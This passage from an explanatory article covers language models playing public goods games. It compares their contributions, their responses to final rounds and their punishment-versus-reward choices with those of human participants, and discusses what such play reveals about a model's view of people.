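| 3 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Both groups respond equally strongly to the contributions they see. Contributions fall in the first group and rise in the second because players in the second would give 5 tokens even if the others gave nothing. An experimenter could test whether the Qwen models update by changing what the other players give halfway through a game.

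Teo also varied what he told the models about the length of the game. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed end. But when told it was in the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. Other models do react to the final round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 38 games, including public goods games with different returns. According to Teo's summary, the 25 models differed as much as 48-fold in how often they cooperated, but stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. A model that stops cooperating then may have contributed earlier for strategic reasons, as Nora might.

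### Similar averages from different behavior

The two groups in the table above look equivalent if you compare only their average contributions in round one. In a real example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results, o1-preview and o3-mini on its low setting gave almost the same average amount, 9.2 and 9.3 tokens. But o1-preview gave either at least 15 tokens or at most 5 about 95 percent of the time, while o3-mini mostly stayed near 10 whatever happened.

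Llama's average contribution of 18.7 tokens was also close to the 18.3 that people gave in the 2006 experiment on which the game was based. But the ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66 for people and 0.06 for Llama, which almost always used rewards. If the experimenters had removed the option to reward, Llama's contributions might have changed much more than people's.

Human averages also combine very different people. Teo found that copies of one model tend to cluster around a single choice, and that a higher temperature spreads out their choices without creating distinct types like Nora and Miles. Even the model size closest to the St. Gallen participants had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.40 from them. This means that in a typical round, the share of players giving a certain amount or less differed between models and people by up to about 40 percentage points, depending on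 the amount.

### What playing reveals about a model's view of people

A language model that gives nothing in a public goods game might still predict human contributions very well, so its choice doesn't necessarily mean it has inferred that people are selfish. A model that always contributes might also predict that everyone else will free-ride.

Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed far less often when they had it reason step by step first. The model was the same both times, so what it had learned about people from its training data hadn't changed. Training can also change how a model plays without teaching it anything new about public goods experiments. Teo found that versions of Qwen trained to follow instructions started with higher contributions than the base versions, and suggested that this training makes models more inclined to cooperate.

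To find out what a model infers about Miles, a researcher would have to ask it to predict his choices. She could show it what he and his group-mates contributed in the past, ask what he would give if the others gave 20 tokens each, and compare the answer with his contribution table.
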